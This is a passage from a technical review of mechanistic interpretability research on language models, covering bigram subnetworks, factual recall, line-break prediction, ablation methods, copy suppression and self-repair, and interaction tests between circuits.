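In most of the tasks so far, the prompt contained the answer or its label, but much of what a model predicts isn't in the prompt. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should lead to "basketball", and "thank" can lead to "you" without help from any earlier word. A head may still read evidence about the answer from an earlier position, but it doesn't copy the answer from there. For these predictions, we can ask whether the conditions for predicting a token are separate from the token itself, instead of whether selection is separate from writing.

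### Common word pairs

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, using how often each pair of tokens occurs. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for parts of GPT-2 and Pythia models that do the same. Their definition of a bigram subnetwork is a subset of a model's weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all the other weights are zero. (They always kept the vectors that represent input and output tokens, along with the normalisation weights.)

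To find these subnetworks, they froze the model and gave every other weight an adjustable mask value between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to minimise

loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model) + *λ* · (average mask value).

The first term rewards bigram predictions, and the second penalises keeping many weights. The masks were gradually sharpened during training until each weight was either kept or removed. A larger *λ* gives a smaller subnetwork.

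The subnetworks were tested by comparing their surprisal with a bigram model's. Surprisal is high when a model gives the actual next token a low probability. The table gives the correlation with the bigram model's surprisal.

| Model | Full model | Best bigram subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

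The correlation stopped improving at about 10 million weights regardless of model size, so a bigram subnetwork takes up a smaller share of a larger model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the token vectors were enough for a correlation of 0.959. The subnetworks that Chang and Bergen analysed most closely made up 0.10% of GPT-2 large but 8.5% of Pythia 160M.

The first MLP layer holds more of these weights than any other part of the model. In Pythia 1B, 82.1% of the subnetwork is in MLP layers, 11.6% in the value and output matrices of attention heads, and 6.3% in the query and key matrices. This is expected if the prediction depends only on the current token, because the model then has no earlier position to select.

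Chang and Bergen also measured how far each layer's vectors would have to rotate to match the vectors for the current token or the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation back to the current token from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the prediction from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The model therefore moves towards a next-token prediction before most of its heads have read anything from the context. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this rotation much better than random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model.

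Finding such a subnetwork doesn't prove that the model uses it. The same search can produce high correlations even in an untrained model, particularly one given token vectors from a trained model. The ablation results are better evidence. Removing the bigram subnetwork damaged prediction about as much as removing a slightly larger subnetwork that Chang and Bergen had trained to preserve the full model's predictions, and sometimes more. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

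Without its bigram subnetwork, a model repeats one frequent token. This is evidence against a self-contained circuit for common word pairs, because removing such a circuit should leave the model able to use context. The same weights probably support many other predictions. Their role also seems to change over training. In Pythia 1B, the correlation achievable with 500,000 weights fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000, and Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses the bigram weights for subtler predictions.

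### Recalling a fact

For a fact about Michael Jordan, the current token is not enough. A model has to combine his name with the relation in the prompt, "plays the sport of". Mor Geva and colleagues described three steps in 2023:

1. **Enrichment.** At the last token of the name, MLP layers add facts about the person to the residual stream.
2. **Passing on the relation.** Information about "plays the sport of" reaches the final token, "of".
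3. **Extraction.** Later heads at the final token read from the name and raise the logit of the answer.

Because a model reads from left to right, enrichment at "Jordan" happens without any information about the relation that follows.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined enrichment and extraction in Pythia 2.8B, using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. One part of a name is usually not enough to identify an athlete, so the model first has to combine the parts. It does this mainly in its first two layers, where attention heads copy information about the earlier name tokens to the last one. The next five MLP layers look up the sport. When the team replaced the output of every attention head after the first two layers with an average, the lookup was only slightly less accurate.

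By layer 6, a linear classifier could read an athlete's sport from the last token of the name with about 90% accuracy. It was nearly as accurate when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks up the sport even when the prompt doesn't require it.

One head in layer 16 does much of the extraction. The team built a classifier from the model's own weights by combining the head's OV circuit with the output vectors for the three sports. When this classifier replaced everything the model does after that point, it named the right sport for 98% of athletes. The full model scored 100%, but only because the team had selected athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

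In this case, the model does much of the computation that determines the token before the head reads from the name. The "Jordan" position already holds the fact in a form that the OV circuit can convert into "basketball". In a lookback, by contrast, the word is in the prompt, and the model first has to determine which position to read.

### Adding up evidence for an answer

The name also holds facts that the prompt doesn't ask for, such as Jordan's country. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that models pick out the right one mostly by addition. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads, so they could calculate how much each group of source tokens contributed to the logit of the answer. For each relation, they sorted the important heads in Pythia 2.8B into three types:

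- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their contribution to the right answer from the name as from the relation. They raise the logits of facts about the person.
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many possible answers, such as a range of sports, without favouring the right one.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both places and make both kinds of contribution.

MLP layers at the final token also raise many possible answers to the relation, whoever the person is.

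Subject heads write much the same facts whatever the relation. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". An invented example shows why this need not cause an error:

| Relation | Candidate | Added by the name | Added by the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | basketball | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sport | NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sport | tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 |
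| Country | USA | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Country | basketball | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Country | France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the sport prompt, the name supports both "basketball" and "NBA", and the relation supports both "basketball" and "tennis", so only "basketball" gets support from both. In the country prompt, the name supports "basketball" more strongly than "USA", but the relation puts "USA" ahead.

The model's outputs fit this account, since other facts about the person and other answers to the relation often rank near the top. Chughtai and colleagues also found that patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, as expected if the heads' output doesn't depend on the person.

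Selection and writing are still distinct inside each head, but the model as a whole reads from both the name and the relation and adds the results, rather than choosing one position and producing the word from it. On this account, removing the name's contribution should leave the model favouring sports in general, while removing the relation's should leave it favouring facts about Jordan in general. As with the two kinds of induction head, neither ablation would separate selection from writing.

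Chughtai and colleagues use their result to criticise how Wang and colleagues studied the two-name task in GPT-2 small. A model completing "John gave a drink to" has to predict a name, and also the right name. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, so the circuit they found explains how the model chooses between the two names but not why it predicts a name at all.

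The evidence for the additive account comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, limited to prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in several other models, but preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the person. The division by source position is also imperfect, because earlier heads can move information about Jordan to the tokens of "plays the sport of", and a head that reads those tokens may then pick up facts about him. This seems to happen in mixed heads, where the contribution from the relation often favours the right answer.

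Factual recall also shows that processing a token as input is different from producing it as output. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this happens partly because training on "A is B" strengthens a lookup from A to B, while the reverse would need a separate lookup. Many models also use different vectors for a token as input and as output. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect.

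### Single units and the contexts that activate them

Enrichment happens in MLP layers, each of which consists of thousands of units with a simpler division of labour than an attention head's. If *z* is the layer's input, a unit adds

*φ*(*w* · *z*) *c*

to the residual stream. The input weights *w* and the function *φ* determine how strongly the unit activates, and the output weights *c* determine which tokens it favours when it does. This is similar to the division between the QK and OV circuits, except that *w* selects a condition instead of a source position.

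In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested how far small groups of components depend on their context. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each either an MLP unit or one of the 64 channels in an attention head. For each of 150 confident predictions, Oskin searched for a small set of components that would still produce the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The model processed the rest of the text as usual.

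Zeroing components also removes support for competing tokens, which could make the test too easy. In 12% of cases, the model produced the right token from the current token's vector alone, with every component zeroed. Oskin excluded these cases and those in which the search failed, leaving 115 predictions. The median set had eight components. Random sets of the same size never produced the right token, and the components with the largest direct contributions did so 7% of the time.

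Oskin then kept the same sets at positions in other texts, where the full model would predict something else. If a set carried its token, the model should still have produced that token, but this happened only 7% of the time. In 89% of cases it produced neither the original token nor the one the full model would have predicted. The components recomputed their activations from the new text, so the low success rate probably means that the new context didn't activate them in the same way. It doesn't show that they would write different tokens if they were activated.

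Two other experiments forced components to activate more strongly. In one, Oskin multiplied a component's activation by four at the position of the prediction. The tokens favoured by its output weights rose by a median of 0.89, compared with 0.05 for tokens favoured by other components in the test, and they rose more in 97% of 360 trials. The set of tokens a component promotes therefore seems fairly stable, although the context determines how strongly it promotes them.

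The other experiment is closer to moving a prediction to a new place. Oskin chose twelve trained units whose output weights each favour a single token. For each unit, Oskin added a vector at an earlier layer that matched the unit's input weights. Activating a layer 10 unit that favours "around" in this way moved the word from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the model's predictions. With the unit's output removed, the same vector moved the word only from 981 to 869, so the unit accounted for about 90% of the effect. The average over the twelve units was 86%. As a control, Oskin added random vectors, which changed neither the units' activations nor the ranks of their tokens.

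When the prompt meets the condition for one of these units but does not contain its word, the unit still favours that word. But a rise to rank 32 does not make the word the model's top prediction, and twelve units is a small sample. The units are also unusual, because only about 0.1% of components write a single token. Most components favour a group of tokens, such as first names or units of measurement, and the model's final choice depends on the sum of many contributions.

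Oskin could also set a unit's condition and token independently, by giving an almost unused unit input weights that respond to one token and output weights that make another more likely. At the lowest strength that worked, the second token rose from rank 578 to rank 1 wherever the first occurred, while its rank elsewhere barely changed (from 778 to 782). 32% of such edits passed a stricter test that limited side effects. Like the algebra of an attention head, these edits show that the architecture allows this separation, but not that training produces it.

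### When to end a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this. In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break.

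Position here means the number of characters since the last line break, not an index or a rank. The model receives tokens of varying length, so it has to compute this number itself, which it does in four steps.

Several heads in the first layer help estimate how many characters are in the current line. They attend to the last line break while the line is short, then spread their attention over recent tokens as the line grows, so the attention left on the line break shows roughly how many tokens have followed it. The heads' OV circuits convert this into an estimate of the character count, at about four characters per token. Each token's vector also contains information about its length, and the OV circuits correct the estimate if recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

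For example, suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first 5 tokens, then spreads its attention over up to 10 more. Its estimate would be about 20 characters when it attends fully to the line break and about 60 when it doesn't attend to it at all. Each head is imprecise, but the heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points. Together, the five main heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true character count, and eleven heads from the first two layers account for 97%.

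Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, while more distant ones are easier to tell apart. A straight line would work poorly because the vectors for high counts would have to be very long for the model to distinguish all 150.

To test whether the model uses this curve, researchers replaced the vector for 42 characters with the average vector for other counts, and the model's decision to break the line changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

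**Finding the space left.** The model also computes the line width by counting the characters between earlier line breaks, and stores it along a second curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current line's character count. Their QK circuits rotate the curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. A boundary head therefore attends strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

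This comparison is another reason for using curves. If each number were stored along a single straight line, the attention score could only be their product, so it would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

Several boundary heads use different offsets. One gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the summed outputs of three heads distinguish every value in the relevant range. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

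In a boundary head, the QK circuit handles the distance to the end of the line, and the OV circuit copies the kind of separator found there. The mechanism also works for separators such as double line breaks or vertical bars. The token that ends the line is therefore partly copied from the prompt, but the model calculates when to produce it.

**Checking whether the next word fits.** In its later layers, the model represents the space left and the length of the expected word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. If it added both numbers along the same direction, eight characters left and a ten-character word would give 18, the same as ten characters left and an eight-character word, though only the second word fits. In perpendicular directions, these cases are separate points, (8, 10) and (10, 8), and the line where the two numbers are equal divides words that fit from words that don't.

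Gurnee and colleagues tested a flat boundary of this kind on real text, in three-dimensional space. The boundary gave a random place with a line break a higher score than a random place without one in 91% of comparisons. Some errors arose because they built the boundary using the word that actually came next, which is not always the word the model expected.

In the "aluminum" example, signals for the expected word and the approaching boundary both activate a feature that raises the logit of the line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features lower the logit of a line break when the next word only just fits. The model first predicts a word, then uses position to determine whether that word can come next, which is almost the reverse of the order in a lookback.

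The model doesn't seem to apply this check to every possible word. If it did, it would take probability from all the words that are too long and give it to the line break, leaving the other words in much the same proportions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model's predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without line breaks, and found them quite different.

The model therefore represents the space left and the expected word in largely separate directions until it combines them to choose its output. Removing the directions for either the space left or the character count mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. A full double dissociation would also require showing that removing the signal for the expected word leaves the model's estimate of the space left accurate.

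## What happens when components are removed or suppressed

If a model uses separate parts to select a source position and write a token, damaging each part should cause a different kind of error. For example, consider how a model might answer the prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" If only selection is damaged, the model should still answer with a name but may take it from the wrong clause, so probability should shift from "Ann" to "Pete". If only writing is damaged, attention should stay on the right clause, but "Ann" should lose its advantage without "Pete" gaining more than any other word.

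Accuracy falls whether the model chooses the wrong position or the wrong token, so accuracy alone can't distinguish these errors. Even when researchers also record attention and the model's wrong answers, the result depends on what they replace the removed component with and how the rest of the model responds.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts, and resample ablation with its output on another prompt, often a random one.

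Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They studied neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones, using pairs of statements that differ in one detail. If a neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, an ablation that sets the activation to *v* has a dose of

*λ* = (2*v* − *a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *a*′).

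A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's signal unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and that its average over all statements is 2:

| Ablation | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 |
| Resample, from a statement with the same activation | 4 | 1 |
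| Mean | 2 | −0.33 |
| Resample, from the false partner | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.67 |

In this invented case, zero ablation pushes the model further towards "false" than a false statement would. The effect of resample ablation can range from none to a full reversal, depending on which input supplies the replacement activations.

Zero ablation can also mislead through the normalisation step before the logits. The model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, express the effect for a head that no later component reads as

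change in logit = (*k* − 1) · (original logit) + *k* · (change in the head's contribution),

where *k* is the divisor before the ablation divided by the divisor after it. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5. If *k* is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. If *k* is 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, and a helpful head looks harmful.

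Rushing and Nanda observed such increases after zero-ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They also examined the 2% of tokens that another head in that layer helped most. *k* was above 1 for all of these tokens under zero ablation, for 99% under mean ablation and for 91% under resample ablation.

Mean ablation preserves whatever a component does on every prompt. If all the prompts end in a name, the average output of a name mover may still raise the logits of names relative to other words. The model would then lose the information about which name to produce but keep some of its tendency to produce names, which could look like damage to selection alone. With resample ablation, a name mover's output from a donor prompt about Tom may raise the logit of "Tom". That error would come from the donor prompt, not from reading the wrong place in the original prompt.

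### Removing half of a head

Replacing a head's whole output removes both its selection of positions and what it writes. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) removed only the selection in several heads of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M by changing the query and key matrices and leaving the value and output matrices alone. In one version, they set the query and key matrices to zero, so the attention scores no longer depended on the words in the prompt. In the other, they restored the values these matrices had after one training step.

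Their task tested whether a model distinguishes the meanings of an ambiguous word, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two meanings were in each of 504 sentence pairs. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the ambiguous word, then calculated *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that these distances explained. It was 0.15 for the intact Pythia-14M and 0.52 for Pythia-410M.

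In Pythia-14M, the researchers targeted two heads in layer 3 that attend from the ambiguous word to the word before it. In the phrase "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended mainly to "friendly", which suggests that it selects by content. The other attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb", which suggests that it selects by position. Two other heads in the same layer served as controls. In Pythia-410M, the researchers targeted the six heads that attended most consistently to the clarifying word across various kinds of sentence, and paired each with a control from its own layer.

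The table shows how much more *R*² fell after changes to the target heads than after changes to the controls. The estimates combine results from models saved at many points in training.

| Vectors measured | Query and key matrices | Extra fall in *R*² | Extra fall as a share of the intact *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M, layer 3 | Set to zero | 0.03 | 21 percentage points |
| Pythia-14M, layer 3 | Reset to step 1 | 0.05 | 33 percentage points |
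| Pythia-410M, average of all layers | Set to zero | 0.001 | 0.7 percentage points |
| Pythia-410M, average of all layers | Reset to step 1 | 0.001 | 0.4 percentage points |

In Pythia-14M, the clear difference from the controls shows that where these heads attend affects the meaning stored at "lamb". In Pythia-410M, the effect was tiny, and there was none in the layer that best matched the ratings. Rivière and Trott point out that the larger model has 16 times as many heads, so other heads may perform the same function.

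The experiment shows that researchers can damage selection alone, but it tests only half of the prediction about separate parts. Rivière and Trott measured vectors rather than answers, so they couldn't check whether the model produced a word from the wrong place. They also didn't damage the value and output matrices for comparison.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a more direct method, which gives equal attention weights to the current token and every earlier one and leaves the head's value and output matrices intact.

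### Suppressing a word the model already predicts

After reading "All's fair in love and", a model may be inclined to repeat "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small counteracts this kind of repetition. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the prompt.
2. The head's query reflects this prediction, so the head attends to "love".
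3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues tested the head's writing and selection separately. To test writing, they calculated what the head would add to the logits if it attended only to one token. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was itself among the ten whose logits fell most.

To test how the head selects positions, one experiment formed queries from the vectors the model uses to score tokens as outputs. For 96% of the vocabulary, the best match was the key for the same token. The match was much weaker when the queries came from the vectors for tokens as inputs. The head therefore seems to attend to earlier copies of the word the model is about to produce, not of the current word.

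They then tested how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains on ordinary web text. To restrict selection, they kept the head's contributions from the 5% of source tokens that earlier layers predicted most strongly and replaced the rest with averages. To restrict writing, they kept only the part of each contribution that lowers the logit of the token at its source. They measured the resulting change in the model's predictions against the change from replacing everything the head writes directly to the output with its average:

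share explained = 1 − (change with the restricted head) / (change with the averaged head).

The share was 95.2% with only selection restricted, 81.1% with only writing restricted and 76.9% with both. This evidence is broader than that of most circuit studies, which use prompts for a single task. The selection figure is on the high side, though, because the remaining sources kept their original attention weights. McDougall and colleagues don't fully explain how strongly the head attends to a word in a given context.

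The copy suppression head uses a predicted token to choose which position to read from, which reverses the order in a lookback, where the position determines the token. The line-ending mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku also starts from a predicted word, but it doesn't use the word's identity to choose a position to read from.

This order applies to the head, but the model as a whole may alternate between positions and tokens. In the two-name task, for example, a name mover head selects "Mary", partly because of a position signal, and raises its logit. A copy-suppression head can then use that prediction to find "Mary" in the prompt and lower its logit.

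The head selects a word by its content, and both of its circuits act on that word, so the word is usually enough to predict which logit the head lowers.

### Backup heads and negative heads

Copy suppression explains GPT-2 small's negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name because earlier heads have predicted it. It also helps explain why removing the model's three main name movers has little effect on its answers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57.

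The small drop is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a missing one. McDougall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of head that do this in the two-name task:

| Later head | With the name movers intact | With the name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit | Attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less |
| Backup name mover | Attends less to "Mary" and adds little to its logit | Attends more to "Mary" and raises its logit |

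Both changes make "Mary" more likely. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the removal, and attributed 39% of the total compensation to two negative heads. Copy suppression accounts for almost all of that share. The 39% figure applies only to this task and model.

The two kinds of head seem to respond to different signals. Most backup heads barely changed when the researchers removed the direction that favours the correct name from the earlier heads' contribution to later queries. Backup heads therefore don't simply respond to whether the name already has a high logit, and the signal they use is unknown.

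An invented example shows how self-repair can make a necessary component look unimportant. The table gives each component's contribution to the lead of "Mary" over "John":

| Component | Intact | Name mover removed | Backup removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative head | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
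| **Total lead** | **2.5** | **2.0** | **2.5** | **0.5** |

The name mover contributes 3.0 to the lead, but removing it reduces the lead by only 0.5. Removing the backup head alone does not reduce the lead, but removing both reduces it by 2.0. A researcher who removed one component at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

GPT-2 small behaves similarly. Gong and colleagues found that removing the main name movers and eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They also proved that a completely inactive backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant component by measuring the intact model one component at a time.

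To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to damage in general.

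Removing the name movers while holding the highest-ranked heads at their original outputs sharply reduced the correct name's lead, which is good evidence that those heads otherwise compensate for the removal.

### Self-repair in other models

Self-repair also occurs when a model recalls facts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the final token, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. After they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer, which they called the Hydra effect.

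Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also compensated by lowering it less when the attention layer that supported it was removed. For attention layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

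Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on general text by replacing one head at a time in several models. They found it for many late heads, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Normalisation alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, a figure they treat only as a rough guide.

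After an attention head was removed, a few neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for much of the remaining compensation, often because they less strongly suppressed the token that the head had favoured. For one head in Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent self-repair is opposition that was there all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose of these neurons and measured what later components contributed to the right verdict. For most of them, the contribution was close to a straight line:

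contribution = *c* + *γλ*.

Here *c* is a baseline, and a negative slope *γ* means the component supports the verdict more as the main signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is evidence against the idea that backup components stay inactive until the signal falls below some threshold.

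A component can have a negative slope without having opposed the answer in the intact model. With *c* at 1.5 and *γ* at −1.5, a component contributes nothing at full dose and 1.5 at a dose of zero, like the backup head in the invented example. Ahmad and colleagues found many components that opposed the verdict before any ablation, but they had chosen components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may be different elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's two-name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven had negative slopes.

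Layers also partly reverse each other's output during normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. Scaling one layer's contribution up or down in Llama 3.1 8B made the next layer's correction grow or shrink with it. The researchers didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain copy suppression there. Their results in the other models suggest that a component's output is a poor guide to what remains in the residual stream after later layers.

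In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew while copy suppression weakened, and by the tenth removal the suppression had almost disappeared. The researchers also hid the retrieval heads' direct output from selected later heads without removing it elsewhere. This did not trigger the backup heads, so their response must depend on more than the loss of that direct input.

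### Unequal repair of selection and writing

Self-repair makes it hard to compare the importance of selection and writing, because the model may compensate better for the loss of one than the other. Rushing and Nanda note informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. They also mention S-inhibition heads as part of a circuit that later layers can't easily repeat. By contrast, GPT-2 small has several backups for its name movers.

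If this pattern is general, ablation will tend to make heads that prepare a selection look more important than heads that copy the answer. This tendency might help explain why Xu found that removing previous-token heads did the most damage to the two-name task in Pythia 1B, though nobody has tested this.

A backup head also takes over both parts of a name mover's job, attending to the name and copying it. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. A correct answer after the name movers are removed therefore shows that other heads can do both parts, but not whether selection and writing can be separated.

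Researchers can prevent self-repair by holding all later components at their original outputs and measuring only what the removed head contributes directly to the logits. This works for a head that writes the answer, but S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend. Removing the S-inhibition heads would appear to do almost nothing if the name movers' outputs were held fixed.

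## How to test whether two circuits are separate

Patching a changed signal into a model is more informative than removing a component, because each hypothesis about the signal predicts a particular wrong answer. A test of separation could have four steps:

1. **Choose prompts that tell the hypotheses apart.** As in the tests on lists of 20 items, each hypothesis should lead to a different answer.
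2. **Patch the position signal, then the token signal, then both.** The third patch shows whether each signal has the same effect once the other has changed.
3. **Patch random components for comparison.** These should match the chosen components in number and layer.
4. **Repeat the test on new templates and in other models.** The new prompts should have played no part in finding the signals.

### Changing two signals in every combination

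In the example prompt, "Mary" is the right name and "John" is the repeated one. The logit differences in this table are invented for illustration, and a positive value means that the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

| Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.0 |
| Flipped | Original | −1.0 |
| Original | Flipped | 2.0 |
| Flipped | Flipped | −2.5 |

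Flipping the position signal alone lowers the logit difference by 4.0, and flipping the token signal alone lowers it by 1.0. If these effects simply added, flipping both would give 3.0 − 4.0 − 1.0 = −2.0. The value in the table is −2.5, so the interaction is −0.5, where additivity predicts 0:

interaction = both − position only − token only + neither = −2.5 − (−1.0) − 2.0 + 3.0 = −0.5.

Flipping the token signal lowers the score by 1.0 when the position signal is intact and by 1.5 when it isn't. Calculating the interaction for each prompt would show whether −0.5 is large compared with the variation between prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 small, the corresponding interaction was about −0.4.

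An interaction of zero would not prove that the signals have separate components. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry both signals as a group, and the signals' effects still nearly add. A nonzero interaction would not prove that the signals share components either, because a later head can combine signals from separate heads. If both signals feed a name mover's query, they may add in its attention scores but not in its attention weights, since softmax isn't linear. Researchers have to patch individual components or directions to find out where the signals are, because this test only shows how they combine.

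### Why additivity depends on the scale

The same invented results look different when expressed as probabilities or accuracies. The second row gives the probability of "Mary" if the model must choose between the two names, and the third gives the accuracy if every prompt behaves like the average.

| Scale | Neither | Position only | Token only | Both | Both, if additive | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
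| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A claim that two signals are additive means little unless the scale is stated. On the accuracy scale, the interaction disappears and the token signal seems to have no effect. Even if the effects added perfectly as logit differences, there would be an interaction of −0.08 on the probability scale.

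The logit difference is a natural choice because components add their outputs to the logits. It also equals the log odds between the two names, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* points out, so signals that add on this scale each multiply the odds by a fixed factor. The paper also favors this measure over accuracy, because a component that removes half of the logit difference may never change an answer by itself, but three such components together would.

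Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the results in the same order. If flipping the token signal lowered the logit difference when the position signal was intact but raised it when the position signal was flipped, no such rescaling could make the effects additive. The interaction in the example is weaker evidence, because flipping the token signal moves the logit difference in the same direction whether or not the position signal is flipped.

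Testing selection and writing needs particular care because an attention head multiplies them, so they can interact even when they use separate matrices. Suppose a head would add 5 to the logit of the right source's token at full weight, but gives that source a weight of 0.8, so it adds 4. Halving either the weight or what the head writes reduces this to 2, and halving both reduces it to 1. If the effects were additive, halving both would reduce it to 0, so there is an interaction of +1. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add exactly.

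Xu reports an interaction in Pythia 1B, found by removing heads instead of patching them. In the two-name task, removing five name movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing five S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33 points. Removing all ten lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26 expected if the two effects simply added. The logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so the model slightly preferred the wrong name. Xu concludes that the two groups together form a second route to the answer, alongside one that depends on previous-token heads. The result is consistent with two groups that partly compensate for each other, but the random controls removed only five heads at a time, so some of the extra damage could come from removing more heads.

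### Comparing with random components

Almost any large change to a model will affect its answers, so the effect of changing the chosen components must be compared with a baseline. Xu removed groups of five heads that had the attention pattern expected for a task, then removed ten random sets of five from the same layers. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation for the random sets. In the sequence task, the model continues lists such as days or months, and Xu meant to choose heads that attend to the current token.

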